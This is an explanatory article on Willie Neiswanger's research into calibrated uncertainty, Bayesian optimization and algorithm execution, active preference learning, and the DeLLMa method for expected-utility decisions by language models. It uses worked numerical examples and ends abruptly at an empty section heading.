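# Willie Neiswanger on uncertainty, decision-making and trustworthy AI

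## Who Neiswanger is and his early work on calibrated predictions

Willie Neiswanger is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Southern California (USC). He develops machine-learning methods for making decisions under uncertainty, mostly where each new piece of data is expensive, as in physics experiments or the tuning of large computer systems. He earned his doctorate in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, did postdoctoral research at Stanford, and started at USC in January 2024. He told USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, that he would most like his research to help discover materials, tools and methods for sustainable energy. More recently he has also worked on language models, notably on DeLLMa, a procedure for making them choose by expected utility.

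### Posterior, expected utility and calibration

Suppose an engineer knows that one pump in ten is faulty, and that a warning light comes on for 80% of faulty pumps and 20% of sound ones. The light comes on. Out of 1,000 pumps, the light would come on for 80 faulty ones and 180 sound ones, so the chance that this one is faulty is 80/260, or about 31%. That figure is a posterior, which is the probability she assigns to a possibility after taking the available evidence into account.

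To act on it, she also needs to know what each outcome is worth. The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a replacement costs 100 and leaving a faulty pump in place costs 500. Leaving the pump in place then has an expected cost of about 154, so she should replace it. Replacement has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of a fault is above 20%.

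All of this depends on the 31% being right, in the sense of calibration: stated confidence should match actual frequency, so that of the claims given 80%, about 80% turn out true. If only 15% of the pumps she rates at 31% are really faulty, she is replacing pumps she should leave alone. (If the true figure were 25%, her error would change nothing, which is one way for bad calibration to go unnoticed.)

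The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $N$ predictions into $K$ bins of similar confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\bigr|,$$

where $|B_k|$ is the number of predictions in bin $k$, $\text{acc}(B_k)$ the share of them that were right, and $\text{conf}(B_k)$ their average confidence. Take 100 answers. A model gives 60 of them at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, which is 75%, a gap of 0.15. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%, so no gap. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09$.

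The ECE can depend heavily on the choice of bins. If 30 of the 40 less confident answers in the example were right instead, both groups would be off by 0.15, in opposite directions, and the ECE would be 0.15. With all 100 answers in a single bin, the errors would mostly cancel and the ECE would be 0.03. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, raise this problem and another: a model can push its ECE towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which tells the user nothing about any particular one. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), avoids both problems. A forecaster minimises its expected score only by reporting honest probabilities.

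### Forecasting a quantity

These definitions suit answers that are right or wrong. Forecasts of a number, such as the current in a fusion plasma, need a different definition of calibration. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (Chung, Char and colleagues, 2020) deals with forecasts of this kind. Neiswanger, then at Stanford, was the third of its four authors, and they presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021.

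A quantile forecast gives thresholds instead of a single best guess. The outcome should fall below the 90% quantile nine times out of ten, and the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles enclose a 95% interval. The forecasts are calibrated if, for every $p$, outcomes fall below the predicted $p$-quantile a fraction $p$ of the time. For these forecasts, ECE is the average gap between $p$ and the observed fraction.

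People usually train such forecasts by minimising the pinball loss. For an outcome $y$, a forecast $\hat y$ and a quantile level $\tau$, it is

$$\rho_\tau(y,\hat y) = (\hat y - y)\bigl(\mathbb{I}\{y \le \hat y\} - \tau\bigr),$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the outcome lies at or below the forecast and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.9$, a forecast that is 10 units too low costs 9, and one that is 10 units too high costs 1. The lopsided penalty pushes the forecast up until about 90% of outcomes lie below it.

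The true quantile minimises pinball loss averaged over the true distribution, but minimising the loss on finite data with a flexible model can worsen calibration. Chung and colleagues proved that for any quantile model with perfect average calibration on a finite dataset, there is another with lower pinball loss at every level and worse calibration. In an extreme case, a model could memorise every training outcome and return it as all of the quantiles. Its pinball loss would be zero, yet 100% of the outcomes would lie at or below its supposed 10% quantile.

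Held-out loss, the usual check for overfitting, did not reveal this problem in the paper's synthetic example. The pinball loss on test data kept falling while calibration on the same data got worse. The loss combines calibration with sharpness (how narrow the forecasts are) in a proportion that nobody chose, and an expressive model can lower it by becoming sharper even as its calibration worsens. In the example, the intervals became narrower than the real noise, so they couldn't be calibrated. Sharpness still matters, because someone who forecasts the same long-run distribution every day is calibrated on average but of little use.

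Chung and colleagues proposed four replacements or additions:

- Model-agnostic quantile regression starts from any existing model that predicts a single value. It collects that model's errors on neighbouring data points, reads quantiles off them, and trains a second model to predict those quantiles. It needs enough neighbours, so it suffers when each input has many features.
- A combined calibration loss, $(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{C} + \lambda\,\mathcal{P}$, separates the two goals. The term $\mathcal{C}$ moves a quantile up when too few outcomes fall below it and down when too many do; $\mathcal{P}$ penalises width, but only where the intervals already cover more outcomes than they should. The user sets $\lambda$.
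- The interval score charges for the width of a centred interval plus $2/\alpha$ times the distance by which an outcome misses it. For a 95% interval $\alpha$ is 0.05, so each unit of miss costs 40.
- Group batching changes the training data at each step. The model learns from batches of similar inputs as well as random ones, since forecasts can be calibrated on average while being wrong in opposite directions for different groups.

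The model-agnostic method had the lowest average ECE on seven of eight standard datasets. On Naval, it scored 0.023, against 0.097 for a neural network that minimised pinball loss. A second test used ten plasma measurements from the DIII-D fusion device, with 468 input features each, and excluded the model-agnostic method because it needed too much computation. One of the two new losses had the lowest ECE on nine of the ten measurements, while the pinball network gave the sharpest forecasts on all ten, as the theory predicts. Group batching had more mixed results. It cut the pinball network's ECE from 0.102 to 0.069 on the Energy dataset but raised it slightly on the Power dataset, from 0.025 to 0.029.

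### Language models as classifiers, 2022

Neiswanger also studied calibration in text classification. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022) asked how to assemble a text-classification system whose confidence one can trust; he was the fourth of six authors. They used BERT, XLNet, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which have 109 to 350 million parameters and are not chatbots. Each model turns a text into a vector of numbers, from which a small classifier computes a probability for every label.

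The team used three tasks, each with a second test set from a different source to measure the effect of domain shift (when the texts differ in kind from those in training). For sentiment analysis, they trained the models on IMDb film reviews and also tested them on Yelp restaurant reviews. For natural language inference, which means judging how a hypothesis relates to a premise, they trained the models on mixed genres and also tested them on sentences from image captions. For commonsense reasoning, the models had to choose the most sensible of four continuations of a sentence, and the shifted test set was deliberately adversarial. The released benchmark covers 120 combinations of model, size, correction method and training loss.

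Xiao and colleagues plot the sizes of the differences and give no table of ECE values; in the text they report rankings and directions. All five models were worse calibrated on the shifted texts than on familiar ones, XLNet by the widest margin. Their four recommendations were:

1. Use ELECTRA. It had the lowest or near-lowest ECE on all three tasks, with and without domain shift, and the lowest prediction error.
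2. Use the larger version of a model if the budget allows. Larger versions were better calibrated under domain shift. On familiar texts they were slightly worse, except in commonsense reasoning, where they were significantly better.
3. Correct the probabilities afterwards with temperature scaling.
4. Train the classifier with focal loss.

Temperature scaling is a very small intervention. Before a classifier outputs probabilities it computes a raw score $z_j$ for each label. One divides all the scores by a single number $T$, the temperature, before converting them:

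$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities, and researchers choose its value using held-out data. The order of the labels stays the same, so the predictions don't change. If each of the earlier 100 answers, which had an ECE of 0.09, was a choice between two labels, then $T = 2$ turns 90% confidence into 75%, which matches the overconfident group's accuracy. But it also turns 60% into 55%, so the group that was well calibrated before is now slightly underconfident. The ECE drops to about 0.02, and getting it to zero would take more than one adjustable number.

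The alternatives to temperature scaling took more computation and were less effective. Averaging several passes with parts of the network randomly switched off ranked second, and averaging five separately trained models ranked third. The authors suspect that the five models were too alike to correct one another because they all started from the same pre-trained weights. Applying Bayesian methods to only the last layers made calibration worse. The corrections generally helped most under domain shift, where they were most needed.

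Focal loss acts earlier, during training. The standard cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label, and it keeps pushing $p$ towards 1 even on examples the model already gets right. Focal loss multiplies it by $(1-p)^\gamma$. With $\gamma = 3$, the multiplier is 0.343 at $p = 0.3$ but only 0.001 at $p = 0.9$, so making a confident correct answer near-certain barely lowers the loss. Models trained with focal loss also did best at lowering their confidence on unfamiliar texts. This recommendation has the narrowest support of the four, because the team compared losses only on the base version of BERT.

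The study is now out of date as a guide to choosing a model, but its tools have lasted better. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still describes ECE as the most common calibration measure in deep learning and lists temperature scaling among the available corrections.

### Calibration of current language models

It is less clear what "confidence" means for a chatbot. It may be the probability the model computes for each word, or the percentage it writes when someone asks how sure it is, and the two can differ. Most users see only the text. Neiswanger said in an interview that language models "typically generate responses with apparent confidence" whether they draw on well-established patterns or go beyond the available data (Kwong, 2025, *What happens when artificial intelligence faces the human problem of uncertainty?*).

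Training is part of the explanation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions before companies tune them to follow instructions and please human raters, and that this tuning makes calibration worse even when accuracy improves. They also found no calibration results in the technical reports of nine recent model releases.

Asking a model outright for a percentage gives a more favourable picture, at least for the best ones. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Guessing at random and saying "25%" every time would score 0.1875, and five of the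 15 models did worse than that. (The Brier score also improves when a model simply gets more answers right, so it isn't a pure measure of calibration.)

Calibration seems to depend a great deal on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 somewhat older models and found that their average confidence was 88%, while 79% of their answers were correct. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and the researchers took the true probabilities from US life tables. When the guess had to fall within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance of being right was 9.6%.

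The gap between confidence and accuracy is large in research mathematics, where the questions are among the hardest. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. After the team removed those that were already solved or badly posed, 87 remained. The model gave itself an average 61.7% chance of success on these but settled only nine, or 10.3%. Settling nine is a remarkable mathematical result, but the forecasts were very poor, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.513. The error would probably be smaller on a neutral list, because selecting problems the model thinks it can solve favors those where it overestimates its chances.

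The model's ranking was still useful for deciding which conjecture to try first. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, and the 17 problems rated at 75% or more included four of the nine that were solved. But an expected-utility calculation needs accurate probabilities, and the model's probabilities implied about 54 solutions across the 87 problems.

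## Choosing the next expensive experiment

The engineer with the warning light had to decide with the evidence she already had. Often one can gather more evidence first, and much of Neiswanger's work is about choosing which evidence to gather.

### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization is a search for the best input to a costly function, using a probabilistic model to choose each trial. The input might be the recipe for an alloy and the function its strength. The procedure is a loop:

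1. Fit a probabilistic model to the measurements so far.
2. Score every candidate input with an acquisition function, a formula that usually rewards both a high predicted value and high uncertainty.
3. Run the experiment with the highest score.
4. Add the result to the data and go back to step 1, until the time or money runs out.

The model is usually a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. It gives a mean prediction and a standard deviation for every input. Both depend on a kernel, a formula for how closely the function's values at two inputs should resemble each other. Take the kernel $\kappa(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, and suppose that before any measurement the model predicts 0 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1. One exact measurement $y_1$ at $x_1$ changes the prediction at $x$ to

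$$\text{mean} = \kappa(x,x_1)\,y_1, \qquad \text{variance} = 1 - \kappa(x,x_1)^2.$$

Say the first trial, at $x = 0$, gives 2. A common acquisition function, the upper confidence bound, adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. With a multiple of two, the scores are:

| Input | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

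Of these three, the next trial should be at 1, because it is close enough to the good result to look promising and far enough away to be uncertain. The tutorial *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) presents this loop as a formal version of the scientific method, in which the model represents the current beliefs and the acquisition function determines the next experiment.

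### Bayesian algorithm execution

Experimenters often want something other than a single best input, such as every alloy above a certain strength or the shortest route across a map. For many of these goals, a known algorithm could compute the answer with unlimited measurements. In *Bayesian Algorithm Execution*, Neiswanger, Wang and Ermon (2021) set out to estimate what such an algorithm would output on a function that is expensive to measure, using measurements at only a few points. They called the task Bayesian algorithm execution (BAX) and their method InfoBAX.

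InfoBAX never runs the algorithm on the real function. It draws many functions from the posterior, each one a guess that fits the data so far, and runs the algorithm on all of them, which costs only computation. The result is a spread of possible outputs. InfoBAX then measures the input $x$ that it expects to narrow this spread the most, which is the one with the largest expected information gain:

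$$\text{EIG}_t(x) = H[O_A \mid D_t] - \mathbb{E}_{y_x}\bigl[H[O_A \mid D_t \cup \{(x,y_x)\}]\bigr].$$

Here $O_A$ is the algorithm's output, $D_t$ is the data collected so far, and $y_x$ is the result of measuring at $x$. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The second term averages over the results the model predicts.

Suppose a convoy wants the fastest of three routes, each with one unsurveyed road, and surveying a road takes a day.

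| Route | Travel time, before any survey | Gain from surveying its road |
|---|---|---|
| Valley | 3 or 9 hours, equally likely | 0.61 bits |
| Coast | 5 hours (80%) or 10 hours (20%) | 0.17 bits |
| Mountain | anywhere from 12 to 40 hours | 0 bits |

In maps drawn at random from these probabilities, the valley is fastest 60% of the time and the coast 40%, an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the valley survey gives 3 hours, the valley is certainly fastest and no entropy remains. If it gives 9 hours, the coast is fastest with 80% probability, which leaves 0.72 bits. The valley survey therefore leaves 0.36 bits on average, a gain of 0.61, while the coast survey leaves 0.80. The mountain road is by far the most uncertain, but surveying it is pointless because it can't be on the fastest route. On a real map, the kernel also correlates neighbouring roads, so one survey improves the estimates for the roads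 around it.

The formula is awkward to compute directly, because an output can be a path, a set or almost anything else. Neiswanger and colleagues used the symmetry of information (a measurement is exactly as informative about the output as the output is about the measurement) to rewrite it as

$$\text{EIG}_t(x) = H[y_x \mid D_t] - \mathbb{E}_{O_A}\bigl[H[y_x \mid D_t, O_A]\bigr].$$

A Gaussian process gives the first term exactly. They approximated the second in their shortest-path tests. They sampled a function, found the best path on it, added that path's costs to the data as if they had measured them, and checked how much the uncertainty at $x$ shrank. They averaged this reduction over many samples to get the score.

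They tried this on three maps. Two were artificial grids with 684 and 2,736 edges. The third was part of California's road network, with each road weighted by its elevation, and the task was to get from Santa Cruz to Lake Tahoe. The tests were computer simulations, with a lookup in place of each survey. On one grid, Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, needed 305 lookups, while InfoBAX was limited to 70. Across the three maps, InfoBAX found the true path with 5 to 547 times fewer lookups than Dijkstra's algorithm.

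That comparison somewhat favours InfoBAX, because Dijkstra's algorithm has no model and can't estimate a road's cost from those of nearby roads. Uncertainty sampling is a fairer comparison because it uses the same kind of model. It always measures where the standard deviation is largest, and it failed to find the true path even with many more measurements, so the choice of measurements matters. The saving also depends on how wasteful the original algorithm was. When the task was to find the ten best of 150 candidates, InfoBAX needed about half as many measurements as trying them all.

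### Particle accelerators and materials

The best evidence from real equipment comes from SLAC, the accelerator laboratory in California, where Miskovich, Neiswanger and colleagues tuned electron beams to reduce their emittance (*Multipoint-BAX*, 2022). Emittance is the volume the particles occupy in position and momentum, and lowering it gives brighter X-rays. Neiswanger was joint first author of the paper.

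Operators must calculate emittance from a series of beam-size measurements, each taken at a different strength of one magnet. At LCLS, SLAC's X-ray laser, an automated calculation needs 18 measurements on average and takes at least five minutes. Ordinary Bayesian optimization requires the whole series at every trial but uses only the calculated emittance.

Multipoint-BAX instead models the beam size as a function of the settings of the three magnets to be tuned and the one that operators scan. It draws functions from this model and, for each one, simulates the scans, calculates the emittances and finds the best tuning. It then takes one real measurement of the beam size, at the settings that should reveal the most about the best tuning.

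In simulation, with 40 runs per method, Multipoint-BAX found the optimum after about 160 measurements on average, while Bayesian optimization needed more than 3,000. At 18 seconds per measurement, that is 48 minutes versus 15 hours. Raising the noise in the beam sizes from 10% to 30% barely affected Multipoint-BAX but made Bayesian optimization much worse.

On the real LCLS injector, the search settled after about 60 measurements, or 20 minutes, at an emittance of 0.62 mm·mrad. This was 24% below the 0.82 that operators had reached by hand with the machine in the same state. On FACET-II, another SLAC accelerator, it reached 4.49 after 80 measurements, nearly matching the operators' 4.48. The team did not run Bayesian optimization on LCLS because one run would have taken several hours of scarce beam time. The twentyfold saving therefore comes from simulation, and the live tests compare the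 method only with hand-tuning.

The evidence from materials science is all retrospective. *Targeted materials discovery using Bayesian algorithm execution* (Chitturi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2023), from a project Neiswanger co-supervised, describes a method that lets a scientist state a goal as a few lines of code. The code is a filter that would pick out the right materials if all their properties were known, and BAX turns it into an acquisition function.

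One of their goals was to find every iron-cobalt-nickel alloy with a coercivity (resistance to demagnetisation) of 2 to 3 millitesla and a Kerr rotation (an optical measure of magnetism) of 0.3 to 0.4 milliradians. Other researchers had already measured all 921 compositions, so the team could hide the results and reveal them one at a time. Another goal was to find recipes for uniformly sized titanium dioxide nanoparticles with any of six radii. The team tested this on 1,997 recipes, using outcomes calculated from a formula fitted to earlier experiments. In both tests, across 20 repeats, the BAX strategies found more of the target materials than random choice, uncertainty sampling or a standard form of Bayesian optimization for several properties at once.

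Chitturi and colleagues also found a trade-off between quick results and complete ones. Their MeanBAX strategy runs the filter once, on the model's mean prediction, and measures the most uncertain candidate that passes. It tended to find more targets early on, so a laboratory that makes each sample by hand might reasonably prefer it, but InfoBAX did better in the long run. SwitchBAX follows MeanBAX until no predicted targets are left to measure, then uses InfoBAX for the next choice, and it did well throughout.

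### Choosing which answers people should compare

Human judgement is expensive to collect too. To train a language model on preferences, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) looked for the comparisons most worth asking about. Neiswanger is the last of the ten authors. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes the work as among the first to formalise this kind of selection for training on human feedback.

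Mehta and colleagues assume that each answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,a)$, and that people prefer $a$ to $a'$ with a probability that depends on the difference in reward:

$$P(a \text{ beats } a') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,a'))}}.$$

They then score each answer by its chance of beating another answer drawn at random. A model estimates upper and lower bounds on this chance, and the method picks the prompt with the largest gap between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound among its answers.

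Suppose one prompt has two candidate answers, with bounds of 0.70–0.80 and 0.20–0.75. The highest upper bound is 0.80 and the highest lower bound is 0.70, a gap of 0.10. A second prompt has answers with bounds of 0.40–0.85 and 0.35–0.60, a gap of 0.45, so the method chooses this prompt. The widest interval belongs to the second answer to the first prompt, but it matters little because that prompt already has a good answer. The method then takes the chosen prompt's answer with the highest upper bound and requests a comparison with a randomly chosen rival.

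For small problems with smooth rewards, the team proved a bound on how far the final choices can fall short of the best ones, even on the worst prompt. The bound shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ comparisons, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons. The proof doesn't cover language models, so there the team had to estimate the bounds using dropout, the switching-off method from Xiao and colleagues' calibration tests.

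The language-model experiments used GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B on four datasets. Mehta and colleagues report gains of over 13% over baseline methods with a limited number of comparisons. However, GPT-4o-mini supplied the preferences during training and GPT-4o judged the results, so the experiments don't show how much human effort the method would save. They also call their results "somewhat noisy", because they could not run many repeats. On quiz questions where a blank counted as better than a wrong answer, their method taught models to abstain more often when they would have been wrong, but the models still rarely abstained.

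Later work has reported much larger savings. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) put the gains in earlier studies of active selection at two to five times. Their own system at Google DeepMind needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match ordinary training on 200,000, again with simulated preferences. Only part of that gain comes from choosing comparisons well, because the system also updates the language model continually as preferences arrive. It also relies on a separate reward model, which Mehta and colleagues did without in their language-model experiments. Asghari and colleagues tried versions without one, but these were not competitive.

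Neiswanger has continued to work in this area. His page on dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists two 2025 papers he co-authored, one on active learning for preference training and one on choosing experiments to evaluate robots.

### When the model is wrong

All of these methods depend on the probabilistic model, and a wrong model does more damage here than in ordinary prediction because it also determines which data people collect. Suppose the coast route could take 2 hours, but the convoy's model leaves out that possibility. If the valley survey gives 3 hours, the valley is the fastest route on every sampled map, so the expected gain from any further survey is zero and the search stops with complete confidence in the wrong route.

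A Gaussian process can fail in the same way if its kernel is too smooth. With the kernel used earlier, the standard deviation at a distance of 0.1 from an exact measurement is only 0.1. The model would assign almost no probability to a narrow peak there, so the search would be unlikely to test for it. Neiswanger and colleagues acknowledge in the InfoBAX paper that a suitable model may be hard to find.

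His papers offer partial remedies for a poorly fitting model. Chitturi and colleagues refitted the kernel's settings after every ten measurements. They also expect strategies that explore more, such as InfoBAX, to cope better with a poor fit. Their tests support this for noisy data. As noise increased, MeanBAX's results varied more from run to run, while InfoBAX's stayed fairly steady.

Miskovich and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's prediction error. Their LCLS run reached a low emittance very early, but the model's predictions were still poor after ten measurements, so the team attributed the early success to chance. The error fell to the level of measurement noise only after about 60 measurements. This check takes little effort, but it can reveal errors only near points already measured. The team also suggests giving the model more knowledge from the start, such as physical relations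 between the magnets or predictions from a simulator.

Neiswanger and Aaditya Ramdas addressed the problem more directly in a 2021 paper listed by dblp. It uses martingales, a tool from the mathematics of fair games, to quantify uncertainty when a Gaussian process rests on wrong assumptions.

Another option is to replace the Gaussian process. *Practical Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Discovery* (Chaudhry, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) combines neural networks with numerical representations from large pre-trained models. This combination beat Gaussian processes on 61 benchmarks involving proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules. InfoBAX could in principle use such a model, but it would have to approximate the entropies that a Gaussian process gives exactly.

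## Making language models decide by expected utility, 2024 to 2026

The methods in the last section need a numerical model of the problem and a goal that a computer can evaluate, but many decisions are described in text. A farmer choosing a crop, for example, may have a market report, last year's prices and a wish to earn as much as possible. A language model can read all of this and recommend a crop, but its answer may not show what it assumed about next year or how it weighed the possibilities. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposed taking the model through the steps of decision theory and leaving the final arithmetic to ordinary code. Neiswanger is the last of the paper's four authors.

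### The four steps

The user supplies a goal, a list of possible actions and some background text $C$. DeLLMa then works as follows.

1. **List the unknowns.** The language model names factors that could affect the goal, such as the weather or the price of apples, and a few possible values for each. A state $\theta$ is one value for every factor. With seven fruits to choose from, there were 16 factors with three values each, which makes about 43 million states.
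2. **Forecast them.** For each value, the model picks one of six phrases, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A fixed dictionary $V$ turns the phrases into numbers, and code rescales them so that the values of each factor add up to 1. If $s_{ij}$ is the phrase for value $j$ of factor $i$, then
$$\pi_i(j \mid C) = \frac{V[s_{ij}]}{\sum_l V[s_{il}]}, \qquad \pi(\theta \mid C) = \prod_i \pi_i(\theta_i \mid C).$$
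3. **Rank sampled outcomes.** Code draws states from these probabilities and pairs each one with every action, so that all the crops face the same weather and markets. The model ranks the resulting outcomes in batches of 32, and code splits each ranking into 496 pairwise comparisons. Neighbouring batches share some outcomes, which helps to put them all on one scale. A Bradley-Terry model, which is the preference formula from the last section with utilities in place of rewards, then finds the utilities that best fit the comparisons.
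4. **Choose.** Code averages the utilities of each action over the sampled states $S$ and picks the action with the highest average:
$$U_C(a) \approx \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\theta \in S} U(\theta, a).$$

This version is DeLLMa-Pairs. Another version, DeLLMa-Top1, uses only the model's choice of the best outcome in each batch, which gives 31 comparisons between that outcome and the rest.

Suppose a farmer can plant apples or avocados, and the only unknown is whether a drought will continue. The model calls a continued drought "likely" and an end to it "unlikely". If the dictionary assigns these phrases 0.6 and 0.2, rescaling them to sum to one gives 75% and 25%. The model usually ranks avocados without drought first, then apples without drought, apples with drought, and avocados with drought. Suppose the fit implies that each outcome is preferred to the next one down in two comparisons out of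 three. Neighbouring utilities then differ by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Only the differences matter, so the lowest utility can be set to zero.

| Crop | Drought continues (75%) | Drought ends (25%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| Avocados | 0.00 | 2.08 | 0.52 |

DeLLMa would choose apples, even though avocados have the best possible outcome. At a 50% chance of drought the two crops would tie.

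The problem with the third step is that a ranking gives the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them. The engineer with the warning light would rank a sound pump left alone first, a replacement at 100 second and a faulty pump left in place last, whether the faulty pump cost her 500 or 150. With a 31% chance of a fault, however, she should replace the pump in the first case and leave it in the second. Bradley-Terry utilities measure how consistently the model prefers one outcome to another. That consistency may increase with how much better the outcome is, but it doesn't have to, so a rare catastrophe could get a utility only slightly lower than those of other bad outcomes. Decision theorists usually measure the distances by asking about gambles, such as whether someone would prefer the middle outcome for certain or a 50% chance of the best and a 50% chance of the worst.

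### Tests on fruit and stocks

Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on two sets of 120 problems. In the first, a Californian farmer had to choose one of up to seven fruits: apples, avocados, grapes, grapefruit, lemons, peaches and pears. The model received a summary of a US Department of Agriculture report from September 2021, along with current prices and yields. The correct answer was the fruit with the highest price times yield the following year. In the second, an investor had to buy one of up to seven securities on 1 December 2023 and sell it on 29 December. The choices were AMD, Disney, GameStop, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and the model saw 24 months of prices for each.

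The main comparisons all used GPT-4. With a plain prompt, the model gave a decision directly. With self-consistency, it answered five times and the majority answer was used. In the chain-of-thought baseline, it listed the unknowns, judged their likelihood and then decided, much as in DeLLMa but without the sampling, ranking and calculation. The original paper plots most of these scores, and *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a rival method, gives them as numbers. The last two rows of the table come from a separate comparison by Liu and colleagues with o1-preview, OpenAI's first publicly released reasoning model.

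| Method | Fruit | Stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4, self-consistency | 27.5% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 38.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4, DeLLMa-Top1 | 66.7% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4, DeLLMa-Pairs | 70.0% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4, DeLLMa at its best | 73.3% | 64.2% |
| o1-preview, plain prompt | 33.3% | 35.0% |

DeLLMa cost between $0.09 and $0.37 per problem, compared with $0.21 for o1-preview. It also raised accuracy on the fruit problems with Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5. These models all date from 2023 and 2024, and their makers have since replaced them several times, so the comparison with o1-preview is weak evidence about current reasoning models.

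### How strong the evidence is

The 120 fruit problems are all the sets of two or more fruits from the same seven, and one year's ranking of those seven determines every correct answer. The best fruit appears in 63 of the sets. Someone who knew only which fruit was best, and guessed at random in the other 57 problems, would score about 69%. The stock problems have the same structure. Statistically, each test is therefore much closer to one observation than to 120 independent ones.

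This also explains how the baselines could do worse than chance, which surprised Liu and colleagues. A method that keeps favouring one bad fruit will lose in every set that contains it.

Chen and colleagues break the results down by number of options, which shows how much can depend on a single judgement. On stocks, DeLLMa-Pairs solved the seven-stock problem and six of the seven six-stock problems, but only about half of the three-stock problems. This is roughly what one would expect from a method that has found the best stock but is not much better than chance at ordering the others. On fruit the pattern was the opposite, with DeLLMa-Pairs solving 19 of the 21 two-fruit problems but missing the seven-fruit problem and six of the seven six-fruit problems.

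Another difficulty is that a good decision can turn out badly. In one problem, GPT-4 calculated from the prompt that apples had been earning $4,636 an acre and grapefruit about $11,117, so it chose grapefruit. The correct answer was apples. The report may have contained enough warning signs to justify apples, or grapefruit may have been the better choice on the evidence and still turned out worse. Telling these cases apart would require results from many years.

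#### The forecasts

DeLLMa's design implies that its forecasts should matter. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing them with uniform ones, which treat all the values of a factor as equally likely. These runs used fewer samples than the main test. With GPT-4, accuracy on the fruit problems fell from 60.0% to 58.3%, or two problems out of 120. Gemini 1.5 also got two fewer problems right, while Claude 3 got ten fewer, falling from 40.8% to 32.5%. With GPT-4, then, nearly all of the improvement over a plain prompt came from making the model compare specific scenarios.

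Direct measurements of forecast quality suggest why. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.062 for GPT-4, 0.064 for Gemini 1.5 and 0.142 for Claude 3, which Liu and colleagues call reasonable. But when they kept GPT-4's forecasts and drew the "true" values at random, the ECE averaged 0.135 with a standard deviation of 0.092. GPT-4's result was less than one standard deviation better than that average, so it could easily be luck. The gap was smaller still for the other two models. They also report an ECE of 0.333 for uniform forecasts, which is hard to interpret because if exactly one of three values comes true, a forecast of one third for each is right one third of the time.

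They also report the average negative log-likelihood, the same $-\ln p$ as the cross-entropy loss described earlier, so lower is better. GPT-4 scored 1.11, Gemini 1.5 scored 1.09 and Claude 3 scored 1.20. Each factor has three possible values, so giving each value a probability of one third would score $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. By this measure, the forecasts contained almost no information about what would happen, so it makes sense that replacing them changed so little.

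The independence assumption in the second step probably doesn't help, because a poor harvest tends to push prices up. Suppose a crop's price and yield are each equally likely to be 1 or 2, but one is always 2 when the other is 1. Revenue is then always 2. If DeLLMa treats them as independent, it will sample revenues of 1, 2, 2 and 4 equally often, an average of 2.25, and the crop will look both riskier and more profitable than it is. Liu and colleagues say they assumed independence for computational simplicity.

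#### The utilities

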